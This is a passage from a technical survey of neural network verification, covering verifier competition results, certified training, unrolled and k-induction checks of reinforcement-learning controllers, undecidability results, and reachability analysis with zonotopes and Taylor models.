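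The 2026 competition included 120 queries from ReluSplitter, some on the original networks and some on altered ones. Queries on the altered networks had three times the time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120, NeuralSAT decided 108, and PyRAT decided 94. The leading tools can thus handle much added instability if they have enough time.

Many units that are unstable over the whole input set become stable after a few splits during the search. The tool in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* checks for these units at each stage to avoid splitting them. The order of the splits also matters, and *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose it.

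### How many inputs vary, and by how much

The lattice networks are easy to verify mainly because they have only two inputs. A verifier can cut the input square into thousands of small boxes, and within each box most units are stable. Their parameter count is also misleadingly high, because their proposer rewrote a more compact design as ordinary fully connected layers with many zero weights.

Having few inputs makes a network easier to verify only if the verifier exploits this. The four leading tools, all of which can split the inputs or search on a GPU, proved all 20 true properties of the lattice networks. NNV and nnenum, which are based on star sets, proved eight and three of them, respectively.

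The sentence classifiers have 30 inputs, so halving each input's range once would divide the input region into about a billion boxes. These networks have only one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, yet PyRAT left 33 of the 1,080 queries undecided and NNV left 181.

Fixed inputs do not make a query harder, however, and inputs that barely change add little difficulty. The VGG16 queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The MetaRoom queries test whether an indoor robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera turns or moves very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The MetaRoom networks have 5,376 inputs and up to 7.4 million parameters, but the best tools decided 99 of the 100 queries.

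Larger changes to the input make more ReLUs unstable and widen the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on each unstable ReLU. That is why Reluplex took hours instead of seconds when the region around an ACAS Xu input became ten times as wide.

### Small margins and linked units

A tool can refute a property by finding one input that violates it, and a gradient-based attack often finds one quickly. The hardest queries therefore tend to involve true properties, especially those with a small margin between the network's worst actual output and the property's limit. A proof succeeds only when the error in the bounds is smaller than this margin.

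In the two-unit example, the first CROWN bound is enough to prove a limit of 3. Proving a limit of 2.5 takes three cases, and splitting the input box never proves a limit of exactly 2.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks in which researchers can vary such causes of difficulty separately. Every query is about a property that has already been proved mathematically. For one type of query, they first use a mixed-integer solver to compute exactly how much an input can change before the network's answer changes. They then ask whether the answer stays the same under a slightly smaller change, so the property is true but has almost no margin.

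Other constructions use units that depend on one another. For example, the difference ReLU(s + ½) − ReLU(s) is never negative. If s ranges from −1 to 1, however, both units are unstable, and a verifier that relaxes them separately with triangles must allow for a difference as low as −0.25. If the network averages many such differences and adds 0.1, its true output is at least 0.1, but the computed lower bound can be −0.15. To prove that the output is positive, the verifier must either split units or use a method that accounts for their dependence.

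Troxell and colleagues also describe networks whose size hardly affects verification time. The first layers of these networks use ReLU units that are off throughout the query's box, which map every input in the box to the same point. The network therefore has only one possible output on that box, however many layers follow. Interval arithmetic detects this without any splits, so extra layers add little more than the time needed to run them.

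### Training for verification, and what remains undecided

Training can reduce the number of unstable units and leave larger margins. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025) describes a method that encourages units to stay in the same state when an input changes slightly. On three image datasets, the resulting networks remained easier to verify as the allowed changes grew, while networks trained with other methods lost this advantage.

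However, verification remains difficult even when networks are trained with proofs in mind. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method that combines attacks and interval bounds. He then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the size of the allowed pixel changes as a fraction of the 255-step brightness range.

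| Images and allowed change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for all allowed changes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
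| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 remained undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, they took up about 35 days of running time.

Of the first two networks, the wide one has fewer proofs, but the undecided queries make it impossible to tell which is more robust. The standard network resists all allowed changes on between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent of the images, and the wide network does so on between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent.

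Using a wider network more than doubled the share of undecided queries for the smallest CIFAR-10 changes, but made almost no difference for the larger ones. The larger changes also left far fewer queries undecided, although their input sets were four times as wide in every direction. This is partly because a query is refuted immediately if the network misclassifies the unaltered image, which happened much more often with the networks trained for larger changes. But the difference remains among correctly classified images, where about 2.3 per cent of the queries for the standard network were undecided with the larger changes, compared with 7.9 per cent with the smaller ones.

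The rest probably arises because training against larger changes forces a network to behave more simply around each image. This training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84 to 57 per cent. An engineer who wants both accuracy and proofs may therefore end up with the networks that take longest to verify.

The competition's certified-training set has ten queries for each of these six networks. Of the 60 queries, 18 had exceeded the original limit of 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with six minutes per query, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 27 properties and refuted 11, while Vibecheck proved 22 and refuted 11.

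### How much the search adds

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. Comparing it with other entries gives an estimate of how much the more elaborate methods contribute. Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982. The difference was much smaller for refutations, with 1,007 for SuperSimple and 1,182 for alpha-beta-CROWN.

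| Query set | Parameters | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 120 | 121 |
| Classifiers of distorted digits | 342,000 to 855,000 | 53 | 64 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 161 | 418 |
| Image-based aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 14 | 59 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 26 | 194 |

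For the malware classifiers, search was almost unnecessary. For the tiny sentence classifiers, bounds without search proved fewer than half of the true properties.

The totals exaggerate the difference, though. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU and has results for only 16 of the 24 sets. In those 16, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, so SuperSimple managed about a third as many. Two of the sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, could hardly contain any easy proofs, because the proposers had removed them. Without these two sets, SuperSimple's share rises to 41 per cent. (Its total also includes 31 proofs from a set in which the organisers penalised it for 14 other answers.)

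Splitting explains only part of the remaining gap. Alpha-beta-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, and its developers tune it to the sets. These advantages made little difference for refutations, since SuperSimple found 93 per cent as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN on the 16 sets. The extra methods are needed mainly for proofs, which a safety guarantee requires.

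### Progress since 2024

The points for each answer and the choice of machines stayed the same from 2024 to 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN won all three competitions. The total scores don't measure progress, because they depend on the best tool in each set that year and on the number of sets, which grew in the main track from 12 in 2024 to 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

The most visible change is the move to GPUs. In 2024, according to Brix and colleagues, the tools in second to fifth place all ran on the machine without a GPU. In 2026, the top eight tools all used a machine with one. PyRAT switched to a GPU machine between 2025 and 2026. nnenum continued to use CPUs and fell from fourth place in 2024 to eleventh.

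New methods have produced large gains on some problems. In a statement reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, the alpha-beta-CROWN team says that clipping, a method added to its tool in 2025, more than halved the number of cases and the total running time for neural Lyapunov functions.

Progress seems to have been slow on the CIFAR-100 networks, which have been in the competition in this form since 2024. Zhou and colleagues earlier proved 121 properties without clipping and 131 with it, on what appears to be the same set. In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. These small differences mean little because the hardware and settings may have differed, but 40 of the 200 queries were still undecided in 2026.

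The best tools already decide every query in many of the other sets, so results on those sets can no longer show whether these tools are improving. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include sets designed to track progress from year to year.

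## Exact checks over several time steps

A solver built to check single decisions can also check a controller over a fixed number of steps. The method, called unrolling, turns the whole run into one query with a separate copy of the network for each step. The query grows with every step, and the solving time can grow much faster than the query.

### One copy of the network per step

Suppose a cart moves along a rail, with its target at position 0 and a wall just beyond position 1. At each step the controller moves it by u = 1.5·ReLU(−x) − 1.5·ReLU(x), where x is the current position. This equals −1.5x, so the cart overshoots: from 1 it goes to −0.5, then to 0.25, and so on. A two-step query, for any starting position between 0 and 1, looks like this:

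- x₀ is anywhere in [0, 1]
- x₁ = x₀ + 1.5·ReLU(−x₀) − 1.5·ReLU(x₀)
- x₂ = x₁ + 1.5·ReLU(−x₁) − 1.5·ReLU(x₁)
- violation: x₁ > 1 or x₂ > 1

The two copies have the same weights, but each has its own activation pattern, so the query contains four ReLU units instead of two. Engineers have long used such searches, known as bounded model checking, to find faults in other kinds of systems. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its tool, whiRL, joins the copies into one large network and passes it to Marabou.

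Unrolling an ACAS Xu network with 300 units over 50 steps gives a query with 15,000 units and raises the number of conceivable activation patterns from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. As with single decisions, most of these patterns never occur. In the cart example, which has 16 conceivable patterns, every starting position above 0 produces the same one.

However, the solver may not detect this, because its bounds get looser with each step. Interval arithmetic puts x₁ between −1.5 and 1, although the true range is −0.5 to 0, so both units in the second copy appear unstable when neither is. It puts x₂ between −3 and 3.25, although the true range is 0 to 0.25. Better bounding methods reduce this error, but in a long unrolled query the later copies still tend to have more units that need splitting.

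Exact set propagation with star sets has a similar problem. If every set splits into just two pieces at each step, there are more than 10¹⁵ sets after 50 steps.

### Why the plant must be piecewise linear

Once the solver fixes the activation pattern of every copy, the cart's entire run is linear in x₀ because the plant adds u to x. A linear program can then decide that case. The method also works for a plant with several linear modes, such as a car that stops moving when its speed reaches zero, because the solver can treat each mode as another case.

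By contrast, a wheeled robot driving at speed v in direction θ changes position in proportion to v·cos θ, which is not linear over any range of speeds and directions, however small. Replacing this function with linear bounds keeps proofs sound, but the check is no longer exact because a counterexample may rely on a movement that the robot cannot make.

Eliyahu and colleagues use the same kind of approximation when the environment is too complicated to describe precisely. Their transition rule must include every change that can happen, but it may also include changes that never do.

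### From a short check to a claim for all time

A two-step check does not cover the third step. A technique called k-induction can sometimes prove the property for all steps by adding a second query, which can start from any state, including those the system cannot reach. The solver looks for a run in which k consecutive states satisfy the property and the next one violates it. If no such run exists, and the property holds for the first k states from every permitted start, then it always holds, because the first violation would have to come immediately after k states that satisfy it.

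For the cart, the property is that x never exceeds 1. With k = 1, the solver finds a counterexample at x = −3, which satisfies the property but leads to a next position of 1.5. The real cart never reaches −3, but the query does not exclude it. Setting k = 2 rules out this counterexample, because the cart can only reach −3 from 6, which already violates the property. More generally, the position after two steps is x/4, which is at most 0.25 if x is at most 1. The two-step check therefore proves that the cart never hits the wall.

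The method also works for *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually. The solver searches for a sequence of k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If it finds no such sequence, a good state must occur at least once in every k steps.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction to whiRL. The new version, whiRL 2.0, alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction. If bounded model checking finds a violation, the property is false, and if k-induction finds no counterexample to the induction step, the property is true. Otherwise the tool increases k by one and repeats both checks.

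### Congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling

Both versions of whiRL analysed three neural-network controllers for computer systems. Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. These networks suit exact methods because they are small and their inputs have clear meanings. Aurora, for example, reads three statistics for each of its last ten decisions. At each step, the statistics for the newest decision replace those for the oldest, so consecutive inputs share most of their values, which greatly reduces the number of runs the solver has to check.

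| Controller | Required behaviour | Steps in query | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (48 units) | Never get stuck at one rate in excellent conditions | up to 10 | No violation found | Seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate in excellent conditions | 2 | Refuted by whiRL, proved by whiRL 2.0 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Lower the rate immediately under heavy data loss | 1 | Refuted | Seconds |
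| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate under heavy data loss | 5 | Proved for all time | 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve (384 units) | Not stream a whole video at the lowest resolution over a fast connection | 2 to 8 | Refuted | Seconds to an hour |
| Pensieve | Not choose the highest resolution over a slow connection | 1 | Proved for restricted inputs | 20 minutes |
| DeepRM (20 units) | Start a job when small jobs are waiting and resources are free | 1 | Proved | Seconds |
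| DeepRM | Wait when no resources are free | 1 | Refuted | Seconds |

For the fourth property, Eliyahu and colleagues searched for repeating loops in which Aurora never lowers its rate despite heavy loss. The search took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, it did not finish within 24 hours, although the query had only 432 ReLU units. Unrolling further was therefore impractical, but k-induction with five steps proved that, under sustained heavy loss, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions.

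The two studies contradict each other on the second property. Eliyahu and colleagues found a counterexample in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum. Amir and colleagues report proving the property with k = 2 and say they used the earlier formulation. An endless series of bad decisions contains two in a row, so the results cannot both be right for the same network and property. The studies may have used separately trained networks, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the proof is weak evidence about Aurora.

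The Pensieve proof is narrower than its description suggests. It covers only a video player that has four seconds of video in reserve and whose last eight segments all took the same time to download, so it does not cover a connection whose speed fluctuates. The download times covered range from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

For DeepRM, whiRL 2.0 went beyond individual counterexamples and proved that when five identical jobs are waiting, the score for starting the second job is always higher than the score for waiting, however busy the cluster is. DeepRM therefore never waits in this situation, even when there is no room for another job. A solver can also measure how badly a property fails. By repeating a query with different limits, whiRL 2.0 found a bound within seconds on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate in excellent conditions.

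These results do not apply directly to the original systems. Aurora used tanh, a smooth function, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. They also changed Pensieve and DeepRM to choose the action with the highest score, whereas the originals choose at random according to computed probabilities. They also left out of the analysis the separate rules that some of the original systems use to override obviously bad decisions.

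### Robot navigation

A larger experiment, reported in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), used exact checks to compare 780 policies trained to steer a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, to a target without a map. Each policy has two layers of 16 ReLU units. It takes in readings from seven distance sensors and the direction and distance of the target, then chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. All 780 had reached the target in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training.

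The researchers checked six properties of every policy. Three concern a single decision and require that the robot not drive into an obstacle when it could turn away. The other three rule out endless turning on the spot, whether back and forth or in full circles to the left or right.

A 12-step check is enough to find an endless circle. Each turn is 30 degrees, so after 12 turns the robot faces its original direction and receives the same inputs as before. Because the policy is deterministic, the robot then keeps turning forever. The sensors are also 30 degrees apart, so after a turn most of them report a distance that a neighbouring sensor has just measured. Amir and colleagues chose this arrangement because it lets the solver link successive inputs without a map of the room and makes the queries easier.

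Single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes, and 12-step queries a few hours. The 12-step queries contained 12 copies of the network, with only 384 ReLU units in total, yet about 29 per cent of them reached the 12-hour limit.

| Training method | Policies with a possible collision | Policies that can turn back and forth forever | Decided circle queries that found a violation |
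|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one property. A single combination of sensor readings is enough for a violation, so a policy that has one does not necessarily crash often. However, the researchers reproduced collisions and endless turning on a physical robot. A gradient-based search found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found, so relying on it alone would have made many unsafe policies look safe.

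Both policies that passed all six checks came from PPO, but one was less useful because it needed twice as much free space ahead as the other before it would move forward. Longer training did not reliably help. When Amir and colleagues compared versions of the same policy after different amounts of training, some later versions had lost a property that earlier ones satisfied. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof about one version of a policy therefore does not carry over to the next, and the checks must be repeated after every retraining.

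### What no algorithm can decide

Faster solvers can extend the horizon, but some limits apply to every method. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies closed loops in which a ReLU network controls a piecewise-linear plant and each action may have several possible outcomes. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake and may slip to either side of its chosen direction. With three outcomes per step, there are up to 59,049 paths over ten steps.

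For a limited number of steps, they translate the problem exactly into a mixed-integer program. A safety violation needs only one bad path, so the program grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of outcomes per step. Other properties are harder to check, such as the claim that the agent always has some chance of reaching the far side within k steps. A counterexample is a starting point from which every path fails, so the program must include all the paths at once. With b outcomes per step, its size can grow in proportion to k·bᵏ.

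Akintunde and colleagues proved that the general problem for a limited horizon is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists widely believe that some of these problems are harder than anything in NP. The general problem is also in coNEXPTIME, so an algorithm can always settle it, though it may take an extremely long time.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every question, even for a plant whose actions each have exactly one outcome. The proof constructs a closed loop that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

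1. The state of the plant includes the symbol that the machine is reading and two decimal numbers, one for each side of the tape. If the next symbols to the right are 1, 2 and 2, the number for that side is 0.122.
2. To move right, the loop multiplies this number by 10 and removes the whole part. The 1 becomes the current symbol, and 0.22 remains.
3. The loop puts the symbol that the machine has just written at the front of the number for the left side.
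4. The tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. This leaves gaps between the possible values, so a few ReLU units can read the first digit exactly.

The loop reaches a particular state only if the machine eventually halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every machine. The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A simulation that stores each number in 64 bits has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many states to check.

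Proofs about particular controllers are still possible, such as the proof that Aurora eventually lowers its rate. But whiRL 2.0 and every similar tool must either run forever or give up on some systems. The later method in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) is sound and complete for a limited number of steps, but sound and not complete for an unlimited number. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends this approach to all properties in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements such as "after every alarm, the robot eventually stops".

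### Branch and bound on the whole closed loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the methods of the leading single-decision verifiers to unrolled closed loops, including those whose plants are not piecewise linear.

The new method first encloses each nonlinear part of the plant between two piecewise-linear surfaces, defined by their heights at the points of a grid. Two earlier tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, encode such surfaces in a mixed-integer program. The new method instead replaces each surface with a single linear bound over a whole box. The bound can have any slope, and the method shifts it just far enough to clear the surface at every grid point. The tool tunes these slopes as α-CROWN does.

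For example, take x² for x between −1 and 1, with grid points at −1, 0 and 1. The upper surface has heights 1, 0 and 1 at these points, and the lower one has heights ¾, −¼ and ¾. With a slope of zero, the linear bounds are 1 and −¼, a gap of 1.25. If the tool cuts the box at 0, it can use the bounds x and x − ¼ on the right half, and the gap shrinks to 0.25. Further cuts don't help because the surfaces are ¼ apart, and only a finer grid would bring them closer together.

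An interface called RAIL puts these bounds and the copies of the network in a single graph. CROWN-style bounds can then pass backwards from the last step to the first, which preserves the connection between the states at different times. In the cart example, such bounds would reflect that x₁ is always −½ times x₀.

When the bounds are too loose, a search algorithm called CLIPPER splits the problem, either on a ReLU unit in any copy of the network or on the range of a state variable at any time step. It uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the final bound the most. A verifier for single decisions has no equivalent of splitting a state variable's range partway through a run.

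Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural network control systems. Four of the properties were false, and for these the researchers only measured how quickly and tightly each tool enclosed the possible states. The table gives the times for the eight true properties. CORA, the strongest of the other tools, represents sets of states with shapes more flexible than boxes.

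| System | State dimensions | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 12 s | 60 s |
| TORA (cart on a spring) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 562 s | 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | Not supported | Not proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 3,941 s | 13 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | Not supported | 265 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | Not supported | 7 s |
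| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not proved | Not supported | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | Not supported | Not proved |

CLIPPER was faster than the mixed-integer programming tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify on every problem they support, by factors of 3.5 to roughly 1,000. It also accepts networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which those two tools cannot handle.

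Compared with other approaches, the advance is smaller. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties and CORA five, but two other tools also proved the one CORA missed, so CLIPPER proved nothing that existing tools could not. The largest system it enclosed was an aircraft with 12 state dimensions, over 20 steps in 14.6 seconds, but the property being checked was false. The largest systems for which it proved a property have six dimensions. The number of dimensions isn't the only obstacle, since every tool in the comparison failed on spacecraft docking, which has four.

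CLIPPER reports the possible states at each step as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the true set is long, thin and tilted, the box around it contains many states the system cannot reach. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the vehicle's turns rotate the set. Splitting the set of states partway through a run recovers some of the lost accuracy. With 96 cases, this made the final set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25 per cent more time.

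All these proofs concern a plant that moves in discrete steps. The competition's original plants move continuously, and the researchers approximated them with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. The proofs therefore don't cover the approximation error or what happens between steps.

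## Enclosing all reachable states step by step

Reachability analysis handles one control step at a time instead of putting every step into one query. It starts with the set of permitted initial states and computes an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can be in one step later. The next step starts from that enclosure. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this step-by-step analysis concrete, and analysis of several steps at once symbolic.

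Each calculation involves only one copy of the network, however long the horizon is. The method also suits plants that move continuously along curves, which exact solvers cannot handle. However, each step's approximation error becomes part of the next step's input.

### One control cycle

A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and holds its action constant in between. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the cycle for such a controller:

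1. Pass the current set of states through the network to get a set that contains every action it could choose.
2. Pair the states with the actions, keeping a record of which actions belong to which states.
3. Enclose the plant's motion during the interval, with each action held constant. This gives one set for the end of the interval and another that covers every moment within it.
4. Discard the actions and return to step 1 with the set for the end of the interval.

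If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the property is proved for the whole horizon, including the times between decisions, which the discrete-time proofs in the previous section did not cover.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, explain why step-by-step enclosure is sound. If an enclosure contains every reachable state at one step, and every operation can only add states, then the next enclosure also contains every reachable state. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the property remains undecided, because the approximation may have caused the overlap.

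The tools simulate individual runs to refute a property. Ordinary simulations of continuous motion have numerical errors, so when a run appears to violate the property, CORA repeats it with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a violation.

The record in step 2 makes a large difference. In the cart example from the previous section, interval arithmetic put the next position between −1.5 and 1, because it stores only the ranges of the position x and the movement u = −1.5x. A tool can instead write both quantities in terms of one symbol α between −1 and 1:

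- x = 0.5 + 0.5α
- u = −0.75 − 0.75α
- x + u = −0.25 − 0.25α

The next position then lies between −0.5 and 0, which is exact.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

Boxes also give loose bounds when the state rotates. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at every step, and the initial set is a square. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool then rotates this box and encloses it in another upright box, it multiplies the width by √2 again. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the original square, and after 50 steps about 34 million times as wide, although the true set never grows. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

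A zonotope, which describes a set by a centre and a weighted sum of symbols like α, avoids the problem. Rotating it or applying any other linear operation only changes the weights, so the result is exact. Curved functions such as sines still need to be approximated, and many tools use Taylor models to do this.

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that is sure to contain the polynomial's error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

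sin x = x − x³/6 + (an error of at most 0.00026).

To enclose continuous motion, a tool has to find a Taylor model for the solution of a differential equation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual method, Picard iteration. For example, a quantity x might start at some x₀ between 0 and 1 and decay at a rate equal to its own size for a tenth of a second. In integral form, x(t) equals x₀ minus the integral of x from 0 to t.

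1. Guess that x stays at x₀, and put this into the integral. The result is x₀(1 − t).
2. Put that result into the integral. The new result is x₀(1 − t + t²/2), which serves as the polynomial.
3. Guess that the polynomial's error is at most 0.0002, and put the polynomial with this error into the integral once more.
4. The error that comes out is at most 0.000187. Since this is within the guess, the guess was valid, and the true solution lies inside the Taylor model.

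If the error in step 4 had been larger than the guess, the tool would have tried a larger guess. When no guess works, a shorter time step often helps.

High-degree polynomials in many variables take up a lot of space. A full polynomial of degree 5 has 126 terms with four variables and 6,188 with twelve. Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and a few quadratic ones so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

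### Polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope has flat sides and no dents, but the true set of states is often bent. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the symbols. The points (α, α²), for instance, form a curved arc, while any zonotope around this arc also includes points far from it. Applying a polynomial to such a set gives another set of the same kind, so polynomial plants need no approximation at all in principle. (In practice the number of terms grows, and tools have to simplify the set from time to time.)

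Kochdumper and colleagues also use this to enclose the network more tightly. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1, an ordinary zonotope bounds the output between two parallel lines that are 0.5 apart vertically. Their method instead uses the curve 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.25, which is never below the ReLU and never more than 0.25 above it, so the uncertainty is halved.

In a 2022 comparison by Kochdumper and colleagues, their polynomial zonotope method was faster than the other tools on most of the control problems. They attribute this partly to how the method stores errors. It keeps them in a zonotope, whereas a Taylor model keeps them in a box, which is prone to wrapping.

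### Why the error grows with the horizon

Let e be the amount by which an enclosure extends beyond the true set. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error of 0.01:

e′ = a·e + 0.01.

Starting from zero, the error develops as follows.

| Factor a | Error after 20 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
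| 1.2 | 1.9 | 455 |

With a factor of 0.9, the error stays below 0.1 over any horizon. With a factor of 1.2, the enclosure may still be useful after 20 steps but is almost certainly useless after 50.

The factor depends partly on the closed loop. A controller that steers nearby states towards each other shrinks errors from earlier steps. The factor also depends on the method, because one that discards dependencies can produce a growing enclosure of a shrinking set. The range of the cart's positions halves at each step, but the enclosure that stores only ranges becomes 2.5 times as wide.

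In a real analysis the factor isn't constant. The error bound for sin x above is proportional to the fifth power of the range, so if x may lie between −2 and 2 instead of −0.5 and 0.5, the bound is 1,024 times as large. Wider sets cause larger errors, which widen the sets further. An enclosure can therefore grow slowly for many steps and then become extremely wide within a few more.

*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) notes that error can also accumulate in Taylor models as the intervals pass from one model to the next. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop tools often had large errors of this kind, and later versions added techniques to limit them.

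Xie and Alanwar identified a limit of Taylor polynomial enclosures that raising the degree doesn't remove. A Taylor polynomial approximates a function around one point, and for some functions the approximation fails beyond a certain distance from that point. For 1/(1 + 25x²) around 0, that distance is 0.2. On the interval from −1 to 1, a degree-10 Taylor polynomial gives an enclosure about 30 million times as wide as the function's true range of values, and raising the degree makes it worse. Chebyshev polynomials approximate the function over the whole interval, and at the same degree their enclosure is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

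Similar trouble arises with the steep S-shaped functions that some controllers use to switch smoothly between modes. Xie and Alanwar used Chebyshev polynomials to prove some closed-loop properties that were undecided with Taylor polynomials. However, their proofs concern a discrete-time approximation of the plant, and replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev ones makes no difference for polynomial plants.

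### Cutting the initial set into pieces

The most common way to tighten a loose enclosure is to cut the initial set into smaller boxes and analyse each in a separate run. The runs are independent, so a computer can do many at once, but cutting each of d dimensions into k parts takes kᵈ runs. With ten parts per dimension, that is a million runs for six dimensions and a trillion for twelve. Marzari and colleagues say this need for splitting is a main limit on how well the method scales. In practice, developers cut only the dimensions that contribute most to the error.

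Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, argue that step-by-step enclosures are often too loose to prove safety. They instead use Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which works backwards from the end of the horizon rather than passing sets forward. For every state, it computes how close the worst possible disturbances could bring the system to the unsafe region. The system is safe from any state where this distance is positive.

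This method accumulates no wrapping error, but solvers usually store the distances on a grid over the whole state space, so the memory and computation needed again grow as kᵈ. One of the two systems Lin and colleagues analysed, an aircraft taxiing along a centre line, has three state variables. If the controller is a neural network, the method still needs a verifier to bound the network's actions.

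### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 problems. All four ran on the same server, and their developers could tune the settings for each problem.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, while JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the CROWN bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN uses. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes a different kind of controller, so it is not in the table.

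The times are for proofs unless marked otherwise in the table. "Boxes" is the number of pieces if the developers cut the initial set into a fixed grid. A 3 × 64 network has three hidden layers of 64 units each.

| System (state dimensions) | Network and training | Steps | Width of initial set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (6) | 5 × 20, predictive control | 50 | Positions 20 and 1, speeds 0.2, accelerations fixed | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
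| TORA, a cart on a spring (4) | 3 × 100, imitation | 20 | 0.1 in each dimension | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12 boxes) | 66 s (240 boxes) |
| Unicycle (4) | 1 × 500, imitation | 50 | Position 0.05, angle and speed 0.01 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21 boxes) |
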